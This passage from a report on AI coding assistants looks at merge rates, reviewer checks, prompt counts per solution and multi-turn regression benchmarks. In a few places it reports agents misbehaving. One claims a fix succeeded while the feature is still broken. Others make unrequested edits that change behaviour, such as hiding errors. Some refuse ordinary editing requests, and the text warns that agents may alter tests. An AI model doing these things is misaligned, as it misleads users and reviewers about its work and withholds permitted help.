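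Many of the other reasons had nothing to do with the quality of the code. Ehsani and colleagues found 142 pull requests that duplicated work in another one. Devin, one of the five agents, closes its own pull requests after a week of inactivity. Human pull requests were also rejected without explanation, in 62% of the rejected cases that Nakashima and colleagues read. Eight of the agents' pull requests and none of the human ones were rejected for being too large to review, although eight cases out of 545 are too few to prove much.

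A merge is also an imperfect sign of quality. Peralta and colleagues found that 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests had needed a reviewer's help. The agent revised half of these after comments, and reviewers changed the code in the other half directly. The help usually concerned missing tests, build settings or local conventions. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that, when timed, nine of 30 merged patches in which agents had tried to make a program faster brought no significant gain or made it slower.

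A raw merge rate reflects how busy and organised a project is as well as how good the code is. METR's method measures quality better because each reviewer had to decide on every assigned patch and give a reason for any rejection. However, METR expects that maintainers may change their standards as agents write more of the code.

### What to check after the tests pass

Reviewers can use METR's three categories as a checklist, starting with whether the patch solves the real problem. Lamb (2026), who maintains the database query engine Apache DataFusion, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that he still sees a lot of "correct" AI code that solves the wrong problem, solves one that nobody has, or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a pull request that maintainers of Mattermost, a team chat program, closed because the changes were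 technically correct but didn't address the parts that made the program slow.

To catch this, a reviewer can work out the cause from the issue before reading the patch, then check whether the patch deals with it. The same bug may also exist in similar code elsewhere, which is one of the things Cognition grades. Another quick check is to run the patch's new tests on the old code, where they should fail. *Merged, Not Measured* found that the tests accompanying 17 of 28 merged performance patches also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show any improvement.

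The second check is whether the patch breaks other code. Searching for every use of a changed function would have exposed the incomplete Django fix described earlier. Unrequested changes also deserve attention, though a long patch isn't necessarily bad. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined passing patches by 18 recent models. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had.

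Tests made up 61% of the extra edits and documentation 13%. To find out which changes were necessary, the researchers undid each block of changed lines in turn and reran the task's tests. By this measure, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unnecessary, against 14% in the developers' patches. A second check also compared behaviour with that of the developers' patch, which favours the developers, and the agents came out 4.5 points behind.

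More important for a reviewer, 89% of the agents' unnecessary blocks changed how the program behaved, for example by hiding an error. It is worth asking why the request needs each block.

The last check is code quality. Lu, Pan and colleagues give an example from a C++ project whose maintainer wanted all warnings to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. A shortened version of what the maintainer wanted looks like this:

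```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Few programs need it.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something closer to this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Few programs need it.\n";
```

Here `std::cerr` is the standard channel for error messages, and `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to the same place. Both versions print the same text, so both pass a test of the output. But if someone later sends warnings to a file, the second version will split the message between that file and `std::cerr`. A reviewer can find such problems by asking what will happen when the project changes, and whether the patch uses the functions and conventions the project already has.

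METR's reviewers judged the code without knowing who had written it, but in practice reviewers also have to decide whether a pull request is worth their time. DataFusion's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers typically closed pull requests they considered "slop" within three days, mostly without giving a reason.

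Roy (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that they did not consider AI authorship alone a reason to reject code. They wanted a limited change, a rationale grounded in the project, validation beyond the automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. De Icaza describes contributors who instead paste a maintainer's comments into a chat and send back whatever the model replies.

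## Counting the prompts it takes to reach a working solution

When a reviewer sends a patch back, the developer can prompt the assistant again, so it is useful to know how many prompts a task usually takes before the code works. Researchers have counted prompts in hundreds of thousands of real conversations, but most of these counts don't measure the number needed to reach working code, because people also write follow-up prompts when the code already works and often stop prompting when it doesn't.

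### From one chance in four to four prompts

Suppose each prompt has the same chance p of producing working code, whatever happened before it. Call the expected number of prompts E. The developer always writes the first prompt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the developer is back at the start with another E prompts to expect. So

E = 1 + (1 − p)E

and solving for E gives 1/p. If p = 0.25, a task takes four prompts on average. Luck spreads the results around that average: the developer finishes 58% of tasks by the third prompt, while 10% of tasks take more than eight.

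Real tasks aren't equally hard, though. Suppose each prompt has a 45% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 5% chance on the other half. The first prompt still succeeds 25% of the time, but the easy tasks take 2.2 prompts on average and the hard ones take 20, for an overall average of 11.1. In the study by Tian and colleagues, ChatGPT's failed repairs also clustered in the harder tasks.

Hardly anyone writes 20 prompts for one function. If every developer gives up after five failures, 59% of the tasks in this example get solved, and the solved ones take 2.1 prompts on average. The same assistant can appear to need four, eleven or two prompts, so an average means little without the share of tasks that people abandoned.

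A report is more informative if it gives the number of tasks solved by the first prompt, by the second and so on, and counts abandoned tasks in the total. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simulated user and 72 bug-fixing tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 31.9% of them in one turn. Independent attempts with the same success rate would have solved 95% by the eighth turn, but none of the eleven agents solved more than 81.9%.

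Conversations with real people raise another problem, because many follow-up prompts don't ask for a fix. Suppose the shop's owner receives the version of `remove_duplicates` that loses Cleo. The owner writes that Cleo is missing, then asks for the list in alphabetical order, then asks what a set is. That makes four prompts, counting the original request, but the code did what the owner first wanted after two. Of the three follow-ups, only the one about Cleo was needed to meet the original request.

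Some prompts are harder to classify. If the owner never mentioned customers without an address, the prompt about Cleo supplies a missing requirement. The owner needed it to get the right list, but the first prompt was as much the reason as the assistant. Counts of prompts also leave out the repairs that people make by hand.

### Conversations with ChatGPT

DevGPT is a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 that developers linked to on GitHub. In *Exploring Prompt Patterns in AI-Assisted Code Generation*, DiCuffa, Zambrana and colleagues (2025) studied 413 pull requests and 250 issues from this collection and found an average of 4.19 prompts per pull request and 3.85 per issue. They treated closing a pull request or issue as a sign that the developer had received a satisfactory answer. But a developer can close a pull request without merging it, or fix the code by hand after the chat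 has failed. People also have little reason to link to a conversation that didn't help, so the collection probably leaves out many of the worst ones.

The average of four prompts may not be typical. Hao and colleagues, who studied the same collection, found that only about a third of the conversations had more than one turn. If the two teams counted in roughly the same way, that third must have averaged about ten prompts to bring the overall average to four.

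Some conversations were far longer. DiCuffa and colleagues used keywords to sort their records into seven styles of prompt. For pull requests, six styles averaged between 7 and 11 prompts and the seventh averaged 146.7. These averages exceed 4.19, probably because a long conversation contributes many records, but 146.7 also suggests that a few very long conversations can dominate a mean.

CodeChat is much larger, with 587,568 conversations in its latest version. It consists of the coding conversations in WildChat, which researchers collected by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations recorded. The users range from professional programmers to students and hobbyists, and they didn't choose which conversations to share. Of these conversations, 81% have a single turn and 3% have ten or more.

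Someone who writes only one prompt may have got working code, repaired the answer by hand, started a new conversation or given up. The conversation looks the same in each case, so the 81% figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt.

The figure was very different in an older version of CodeChat, from 2025, where 68% of the 82,845 conversations had several turns. The new version is seven times as large, so most of its conversations were not in the old one, which probably explains much of the difference. The older figure is also hard to reconcile with that version's other data, because only 55% of its English conversations had several turns, so the share in all other languages would have to be about 90%. *WildChat* (2024) reports several turns in about 41% of the roughly one million conversations in its first release, which cover coding and all other topics. The share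 of conversations with follow-up prompts depends heavily on whose conversations are sampled.

### Why people kept prompting ChatGPT

The 2025 version of CodeChat is more useful for finding out why people continued. The researchers drew 400 pairs of consecutive prompts from its longer conversations, and both a language model and one of the researchers classified why the developer sent the second prompt. In 37.8% of the pairs, the developer had moved on to a different use for the code or a different problem. In another 12.8%, the developer asked for additional functionality. So about half of these follow-up prompts were new requests that a perfect answer to the previous prompt would not have prevented.

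Another 14.8% added a requirement that the developer had left out, like the prompt about Cleo. The remaining third or so fell into eight smaller categories, including erroneous responses from ChatGPT.

To see whether errors came in runs, the researchers examined 681 sequences of three consecutive follow-up prompts about building business tools, the topic with the longest conversations. In 16.0% of the sequences, the developer changed to a different use three times in a row. In 1.9%, or about 13 sequences, the developer reacted to an erroneous response three times in a row. Developers in long conversations were therefore much more often making new requests than repeatedly trying to fix one bug.

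Some conversations did stay with one task. The researchers identified them by checking whether the code in each reply resembled the code in the reply before. In 16,479 conversations the assistant produced at least two similar versions in a row, and these conversations allow a rough test of the 1/p model. If every prompt had the same chance of ending the task, the share of conversations that stop would be the same at each step. Instead it falls:

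| Versions so far | Conversations that got this far | Share that stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,479 | 37% |
| 3 | 10,334 | 28% |
| 4 | 7,433 | 24% |
| 5 | 5,622 | 21% |

More than a quarter of these conversations (4,425) went past five versions. A mix of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, because the easy ones end early and the hard ones remain. So would a mix of people who keep extending a program and people who accept the first version that runs. A conversation may also have stopped either because the user succeeded or because they gave up.

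### Whether the code improved from turn to turn

The researchers also ran static analysers on each version of the code in these conversations and recorded how often each type of problem appeared. In Python, the share of versions with an undefined variable, a name the code uses without giving it a value, rose from 23.5% at the first turn to 32.8% by the fifth. In Java, the share with missing documentation fell from 78.1% to 63.4% over the five turns. The most common problems in JavaScript, C++ and C# showed no clear trend.

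Although an undefined variable normally crashes a Python program, there are two reasons to doubt that the first result means repeated prompting made the code worse. In a chat, later replies often contain only the part of the program that changed, and that part can use names defined in an earlier reply. The analyser checks only the fragment and reports those names as undefined. The group of conversations also shrinks from turn to turn, so the figure for the fifth turn covers only those that lasted that long, which probably involved harder tasks.

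The fall in missing documentation is easier to believe, although it concerns comments and not whether the code works. The latest version of CodeChat supports the more modest conclusion that, in conversations of at least five turns, the problems analysers find don't consistently become rarer as the conversation goes on.

The researchers also read 267 cases in which one reply had a syntax error, which stops a program from running, and the next reply had none. In 22.8% of these cases, the developer had pointed out the mistake and asked for a fix. In 10.9% the developer had only asked for the complete program, and in 3.0% they had changed to a different use, so the error may have disappeared just because ChatGPT wrote new code. These cases show that a follow-up prompt can remove a bug nobody had mentioned, but they include no failed repairs, so we can't tell from them which kind of prompt works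 best.

### Sessions with coding agents

People usually send a coding agent more messages than they send a chatbot. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a median of five user messages per session with Claude Code and three with agents built into code editors. Means are higher than medians because of a few very long sessions. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of the load agents place on servers, the mean was more than nine requests per session, and one session in a hundred had over 137.

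The most detailed public record of such sessions is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), collected from open-source developers who had installed a tool from the company Entire. The tool saves the full record of each agent session next to the code in a public GitHub project. By September 2026 the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects, and 68.8% of the sessions were with Claude Code. About 16% came from Entire's own project. The developers are early adopters working in public, so the results may not carry over to companies with private code.

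Baumann and colleagues had a language model decide whether each user prompt was pushback, meaning a follow-up prompt that corrects or rejects what the assistant did or reports that it failed. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent while it was working in another 4.5%. They accepted the agent's work without visible complaint in about half of all turns, so the 1/p formula would predict about two prompts for each piece of work that a user accepts.

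That calculation wrongly treats every pushback as a needed repair. Baumann and colleagues divide pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports. Their example of a failure report is clearly a repair, because the agent announced a successful fix and the user sent a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken. But the instructions for the classifying model also count a change of mind as a correction, such as "on second thought, skip the tests." In one session, the user first wanted to hide a command and then decided to remove it altogether. An agent that had hidden the command perfectly would still have received the second prompt.

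It is uncertain how often this happens. In the April release, Baumann and colleagues had a model sort each session's user into a type. The most common type mostly made precise corrections while keeping the same goal. Users who changed their goal accounted for 5% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and for about 10% of the others. This suggests that when users push back, they are mostly asking for their original goal in a different form, although a user with a stable goal can still be fussy.

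The classification is rough. On 100 prompts that two people had labelled, the chosen model matched their decision between pushback and no pushback 79% of the time. The two people, working separately, had agreed with each other on 94% of 90 prompts. The 45.7% figure is therefore less reliable than the general finding that pushback is very common. The rate changed little between January and September 2026, although models improved a good deal in that period. Perhaps developers gave the newer models harder work.

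Some kinds of work drew much more pushback than others. Prompts about the visible part of an application, such as its layout, had a pushback rate of 74%. Visual details are hard to describe in advance, so developers often work out what they want by seeing a version that isn't right. Requests to write code also drew more pushback than requests to explain or test it.

Some failures make users repeat themselves. In one session, which the model scored at 10 out of 100, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections. In another, the user asked the agent to update a README file, the text that introduces a project, but it started running installation commands. The user interrupted and resent the original request word for word.

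### What the sessions left behind

SWE-chat also records which lines of code the developer committed, or saved to the project's history. In the September data, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote was committed, up from 44.3% in the April release. The total includes code that the agent later replaced, so the percentage falls each time the user makes the agent start again.

In the April data, people deleted 42.2% of the agents' lines before committing, and agents overwrote 9.3% themselves, typically after pushback. Deleting unwanted lines by hand doesn't add to the number of follow-up prompts, so prompt counts understate the work of getting from a first version to an acceptable one.

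Better models may explain part of the rise to 59.4%, but the number of projects in the sample also more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. Deleted code was not always bad, since some of it may have been an experiment the developer never meant to keep.

A model also scored the success of every session from 0 to 100. In the September data, 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50, so most of the sessions with pushback still made some progress. But a score of 50 can mean that half the requests remained unfinished, and two people who independently scored 90 sessions agreed only moderately.

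More important, the collection is missing many failures. The tool publishes a session only when the developer commits something, so a session in which the developer throws away all of the agent's work leaves no record. Baumann and colleagues expect this to make success rates look too high. It also lowers prompt counts, as in the earlier example, where leaving out the developers who gave up after five prompts gave an average of 2.1.

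### Fewer interventions at Anthropic

Anthropic makes Claude Code, so it can also see the sessions that end without a working solution. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, among its own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled.

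This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that people needed to steer less as models improved, because interventions fell without results getting worse. But Claude itself judged which tasks were difficult and which had succeeded. Anthropic's employees are also unusually well placed to learn how to use Claude, so some of the change may come from their practice rather than the model.

Data from Claude Code's customers show how the count changes with experience. People with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. The experienced users were also more than twice as likely to let Claude act without asking permission. New users approve or refuse each action, so they rarely have to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. A higher rate of interruption can therefore accompany more trust.

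Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Other users had already got enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). So at least 19% of the interruptions were optional, and perhaps half were needed.

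### The person who writes the prompts

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a broader group, with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. This is close to the average for the pull requests in DevGPT, but an agent does much more work per prompt. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and some led to more than a hundred.

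The amount of work per prompt also depended on the user's expertise at the task, which Claude rated from each session on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never written Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a script must follow. A prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in typical novice sessions, and to 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Two people with the same project could therefore need very different numbers of prompts, even with the same model.

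Users with more expertise also tended to have better outcomes. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success when Claude judges that the user achieved their goal and the session contains firm evidence, such as passing tests or a commit that matches the work. A session has run into trouble when there is clear evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test or an annoyed user. If such a session fails and produces no code, Anthropic counts it as abandoned.

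| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject helped nearly as much as mastery. Having a software job mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%.

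Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, subject, month and estimated value, which makes it less likely that experts chose easier tasks. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one criterion for expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. A user whose session is going well may look more competent than one who is stuck, so some of the difference between the columns could arise because success raised the expertise rating.

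Abandoned sessions can distort a count of prompts. Nearly one in five novice sessions that ran into trouble ended with no code, and many of these were probably short. A team that averages the prompts in its novices' sessions could easily get a low number and wrongly conclude that the assistant suits beginners.

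## Checking that follow-up prompts have not broken the code

The shop's fourth version of `remove_duplicates` returns the right customers but is clumsy, so the owner might ask the assistant to make it shorter. The reply could be this:

```python
def remove_duplicates(customers):
    return list({c["email"]: c for c in customers}.values())
```

This common Python idiom builds a dictionary with one entry per address, so a later record replaces an earlier one with the same address. On the shop's list it returns Ana R. and Cleo. The owner asked for a change of style, but the new code introduced a regression by dropping Ben and replacing Ana's first record with her second.

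An assistant often answers a follow-up prompt by rewriting the whole function, and any rewritten line may contain a new error. The model's input also still contains its earlier mistakes and any requests the user has since withdrawn. A static analyser, like those used on each version in the CodeChat study, won't detect that a name such as Ben is missing from the output, but a test that checks for the name will.

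### Nine requests that should change nothing

*CodeChat-Eval* (Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of regression on 542 Python tasks, 164 from HumanEval and 378 from MBPP, using EvalPlus's larger test sets. A model first writes a function and then receives nine follow-up prompts, none of which should change what the function returns, so the same tests can grade all ten versions.

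The follow-up prompts come from a collection of changes that developers had requested in real conversations. Guo and colleagues sorted them by how deep the change goes:

- Cosmetic requests concern readability, such as adding comments or renaming a variable.
- Structural requests rearrange the code, for example to avoid deeply nested conditions.
- Semantic requests change how the function computes its result, for example by avoiding recursion.

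They also recorded whether each request adds, removes or modifies something. They discarded 11 of the 169 requests that would have interfered with the grading, such as a request for a better function name, because the tests call the function by its original name.

Each conversation has three requests of each depth, in random order. At each turn, the software goes through the unused requests of the scheduled depth until a second model judges that one suits the current code. For example, a request to remove comments does not suit code that has none. The second model was right in 91 of 100 sampled decisions.

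All eight models lost correctness between the first version and the tenth:

| Model | Decline on HumanEval | Decline on MBPP | Average turns before the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.3% | 27.1% | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 19.2% | 24.4% | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.5% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 33.8% | 42.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B | 27.9% | 39.7% | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.4% | 56.4% | 3.6 |
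| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 47.9% | 52.0% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 69.2% | 2.3 |

These declines are relative. On one of the two benchmarks, the models' average pass rate fell 28.3 points, from 82.2% to 53.9%. Guo and colleagues report this as a 34.4% decline because 28.3 is 34.4% of 82.2.

A relative decline over nine follow-up turns can be converted into a loss per turn. If a share r of the working code survives each turn, r⁹ survives all nine. For the smallest and largest declines in the table:

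- GPT-5 Nano on HumanEval: r = (1 − 0.192)^(1/9) ≈ 0.977, a loss of 2.3% per turn
- Llama 3.1 8B on MBPP: r = (1 − 0.692)^(1/9) ≈ 0.877, a loss of 12.3% per turn

These are net losses, because follow-up prompts sometimes repair broken code by accident. The gross breakage rate is higher, especially for some kinds of request. Semantic requests broke working code 21% of the time on average (7.3% for the most robust model, 34.0% for the least robust). Requests to add something broke working code 17% of the time.

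The models usually did what the prompt asked. They carried out the request in 73% of the turns that ended with failing code and 81% of the turns that ended with passing code. This small difference suggests that ignoring the request was not the main problem. However, a model graded whether each request was carried out, and a manual check found that only 75% of its verdicts were right.

The loss per turn in the study is a poor forecast for a current agent. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, and none of the models could run the tests between turns. Real developers may also ask for fewer semantic changes, which made up a third of the study's requests. The ranking of requests by risk is still useful for deciding which changes to check most carefully.

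### Why earlier turns get in the way

The damage could come from the length of the conversation, from how the requests divide the work, or from the model building on its own earlier answers. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) includes two controls that help separate these causes.

Their benchmark turns 792 programming prompts into 2,376 conversations of three turns each. Every conversation leads to the same program as its original prompt, so the same tests can grade both. The user asks for more functionality at each turn in "expansion" conversations, revises earlier instructions in "editing" conversations, and asks for the code to be restructured in "refactor" conversations. A program succeeds only if it passes tests of both correctness and security.

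GPT-5 succeeded on 51.4% of the original prompts, 44.3% of the refactor conversations, 40.0% of the editing conversations and 34.9% of the expansion conversations. Claude Opus 4 fell from 51.9% to 30.8% on expansion. Some of the drop comes from refusals rather than broken code, since Claude Sonnet 4 refused 2.7% of the requests in editing and expansion conversations and none of the single prompts.

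For the first control, the researchers replaced the first two turns with unrelated programming tasks. This made the input about twice as long as in an expansion conversation, but most models did no worse. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 56.8% on single prompts, 58% after two unrelated turns and 38.7% on expansion. Length alone therefore can't explain the drop, at least for inputs of a few hundred tokens, though a session with a coding agent can be far longer.

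The second control joined the three expansion requests into one long prompt, so the model saw them all before writing any code:

| Model | Original prompt | Three requests in one prompt | Three separate turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 56.8% | 51.8% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.5% | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |

Dividing the work into three requests lowered the score by 3 to 5 points. It fell another 11 to 13 points only when the model had to answer each request before seeing the next. The most likely cause is that the model keeps building on code it wrote for a smaller problem.

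An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion and covers more than code. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a small model act as the user, revealing at most one piece per turn. For example, when asking for a function that checks whether a bank account ever goes below zero, the simulated user first states the general aim and only later mentions that the balance starts at zero. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 conversations.

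Performance was on average 39% lower, in relative terms, than with the complete instruction. On Python functions, GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.4% to 68.1%. When the models received the same pieces together as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance. In the conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) note that each conversation received the score of its best attempt, which favoured the conversations.

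Most of the loss was in reliability. When the researchers repeated a conversation ten times, the best runs were only 16% worse than with a complete instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to propose a full solution too early, guess the missing details and keep those guesses even after the user supplied the real requirement. They also gave too little weight to the middle turns.

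Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute models' worse performance in multi-turn conversation to a mismatch between what users mean and what models assume, rather than a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, showed that training can remove much of this drop. They trained small models to answer in a conversation as they would answer a complete prompt, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-prompt performance.

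### Retests on newer models

Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. Laban suspected that users who change their minds would cause larger losses than his simulated users did.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned existing tasks into seven-turn conversations in which the user adds details, revises others and moves on from a related task, so that the request matches the original by the last turn. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 86% to 80% (three tasks) and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 86% to 84% (one task), while DeepSeek V3.2's stayed at 76%.

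Three other models dropped to zero. Agents such as GPT-5.1 used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly searching through files, so these zeros reflect the limit more than regressions.

GPT-5.5's score fell much more on school mathematics, from 99% to 80.5%. An agent can reread the project's files to check their current state, while a model in a mathematics chat has only the conversation to rely on. The mild result on SWE-bench Verified may also be partly due to contamination, since a model that has memorized the fix depends less on what the user says.

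### Simulated users on larger tasks

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Interact*, found a much larger drop on newer and harder tasks. They took 75 tasks from three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, and withheld the full description from the agent. Another model, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, had the description and played the user. It opened with a brief, vague request, read the agent's changes and revealed the remaining requirements one at a time. Its short, exacting messages imitated the most common type of user in SWE-chat. The researchers graded the final code with the benchmarks' original tests and grading criteria.

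| Model | Full description at the start | Requirements over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks, and GPT-5.5's average cost per attempt rose from $2.78 to $9.84. The drop doesn't depend much on the simulated user's fussy manner. GPT-5.5 still solved only 29.3% of tasks with a neutral user, who needed about half as many messages to give the requirements.

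GPT-5.5 labeled the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful attempts. About a third of the labels were programming errors, and another third were requirements from an earlier turn that the agent never implemented. Misunderstandings made up 14%. In another 12%, the simulated user had failed to mention something necessary, which is a flaw in the benchmark rather than the agent. Regressions made up less than a tenth. On large tasks, checking for broken code isn't enough, because the agent may also have missed something the user asked for earlier.

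Who the user is matters even more in Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *SWE-Journey*. The benchmark has 30 long tasks with 594 steps in total, and its simulated users belong to four groups that the researchers derived from SWE-chat. Each user inspects the project, runs tests and becomes more or less confident in the assistant, and ends the session if confidence reaches zero. As in SWE-bench, separate tests cover new and existing functionality. The figures below are shares of tests passed, averaged over 13 models:

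| Simulated user | New functionality | Existing functionality | Turns per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | 23.0% | 84.6% | 13.6 |
| Product manager | 30.5% | 85.8% | 7.8 |
| New developer | 35.6% | 88.2% | 25.8 |
| Software architect | 78.5% | 97.5% | 25.9 |

The assistants broke about 12% of the existing tests when working with new developers and 2.5% with software architects, though both groups had sessions of the same length. More turns need not break more code if the user knows what to ask for. Later turns also repaired more than they broke, as the share of new functionality that worked was 3.5 percentage points higher at the end of a session than when the user had first accepted each stage.

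Deng and colleagues also gave 11 of the models all the requirements in one prompt. Every model did better this way than with simulated non-coders, product managers and new developers, but worse than with simulated architects. The architects' advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the simulated users could check whether a step passed its tests, and an architect can turn a failed test into a precise correction.

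A model also judged what mistakes the assistants made. Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the wrong part of the code in about 30% of turns, and the weakest model did so in more than 60%. Claude Opus 5 asked the user for input in 55% of turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19%, but they passed almost the same share of the tests, so asking more often does not guarantee better code.

### How realistic the simulated users are

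Both benchmarks depend on a model behaving like a real user. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, compared several simulated users with real ones in 89 recorded sessions. Each simulator wrote a reply at every point where the real user had replied, and another model rated how similar the simulated and real replies were in content and style. SWE-Interact's simulator scored 35.0 out of 100. The paper's own simulator, which works from a list of what the recorded user wanted and the conditions that prompted each request, scored 53.2.

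In a second test, the researchers replayed each session with two agents, one told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. A realistic simulated user should be easier to satisfy when the agent avoids those actions. With SWE-Interact's simulator, the agent told to avoid them won 50.6% of the comparisons, no better than chance. With the researchers' simulator, it won 66.3%.

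In 70.2% of its replays, SWE-Interact's simulator requested work that the real user never wanted, and in 53.4% it asked for something too early. Unneeded requests give an agent more chances to break things, so the halved scores may overstate the drop a patient developer would see. But the comparison is not entirely fair to SWE-Interact, because Kim and colleagues ran its simulator on a different model and gave it goals from their own system. They didn't test SWE-Journey's simulator.

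The study's own simulator is far from perfect. When 16 people read replays of their own sessions, they marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Simulated users are good enough to show that agents have trouble when requirements arrive in pieces, but the size of the loss for real users is uncertain.

### Rerunning the tests and starting again

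The safest routine is to write a test for each requirement when it comes up, rerun all the tests after each turn, and save every version of the code that passes. Writing each test right away also guards against dropped requirements, since nobody has to remember them later.

The old tests may say nothing about a new request. Suppose the owner of the shop asks for the customers in alphabetical order. The existing test expects Ana, Ben and Cleo, who were already in that order, so it passes whether or not the assistant has sorted anything. A useful test starts from a list in the wrong order:

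```python
def test_alphabetical_order():
    result = remove_duplicates([
        {"name": "Cleo", "email": None},
        {"name": "Ben",  "email": None},
    ])
    assert [c["name"] for c in result] == ["Ben", "Cleo"]
```

Both tests then have to pass after the next prompt, even if that prompt is only a request for shorter code. An agent can run the tests, but the person should check that it hasn't changed them.

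If a test fails, its output is a good follow-up prompt. Rawal and colleagues let Aider, an open-source coding agent, see the results of the grading tests and try again. With the model o3, success on expansion conversations rose from 37.8% to 78.1% after one retry and to 92.7% after up to three. A developer's own tests will usually be less complete than a benchmark's, so the gain in practice should be smaller.

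When repairs keep failing, it may be better to start again. Laban and colleagues tested an easier remedy, restating every requirement in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's average on four kinds of task from 59.1% to 76.6%. Giving the same list at the start of a fresh conversation produced 90.9%, about 14 points more, because the earlier attempts were no longer in the model's input.

The Decoder reports the researchers' advice: have the model summarise all the requests, then open a new conversation with that summary. The user should correct the summary first, because it can carry over the misreading that caused the trouble. For the shop, a complete prompt might be:

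> Write a Python function `remove_duplicates(customers)`. Two records belong to the same customer if they have the same email address. Keep the first of them. Keep every record without an address. Preserve all fields, and return the records in alphabetical order by name.

The developer should restore the last version that passed its tests before starting a new conversation with a coding agent, because the failed attempts are in the files as well as in the old conversation.

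None of these experiments measured how many failed repairs to allow before restarting. Reasonable signs that it is time to restart are a test that breaks again after a repair, or code that follows an instruction the user has withdrawn. Restarting also requires the user to know everything they want. In SWE-Journey, simulated architects got better results over 26 turns than models given one full specification, so someone who reads code well may do better to keep correcting it as long as the tests still pass.

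## Finding and counting code smells

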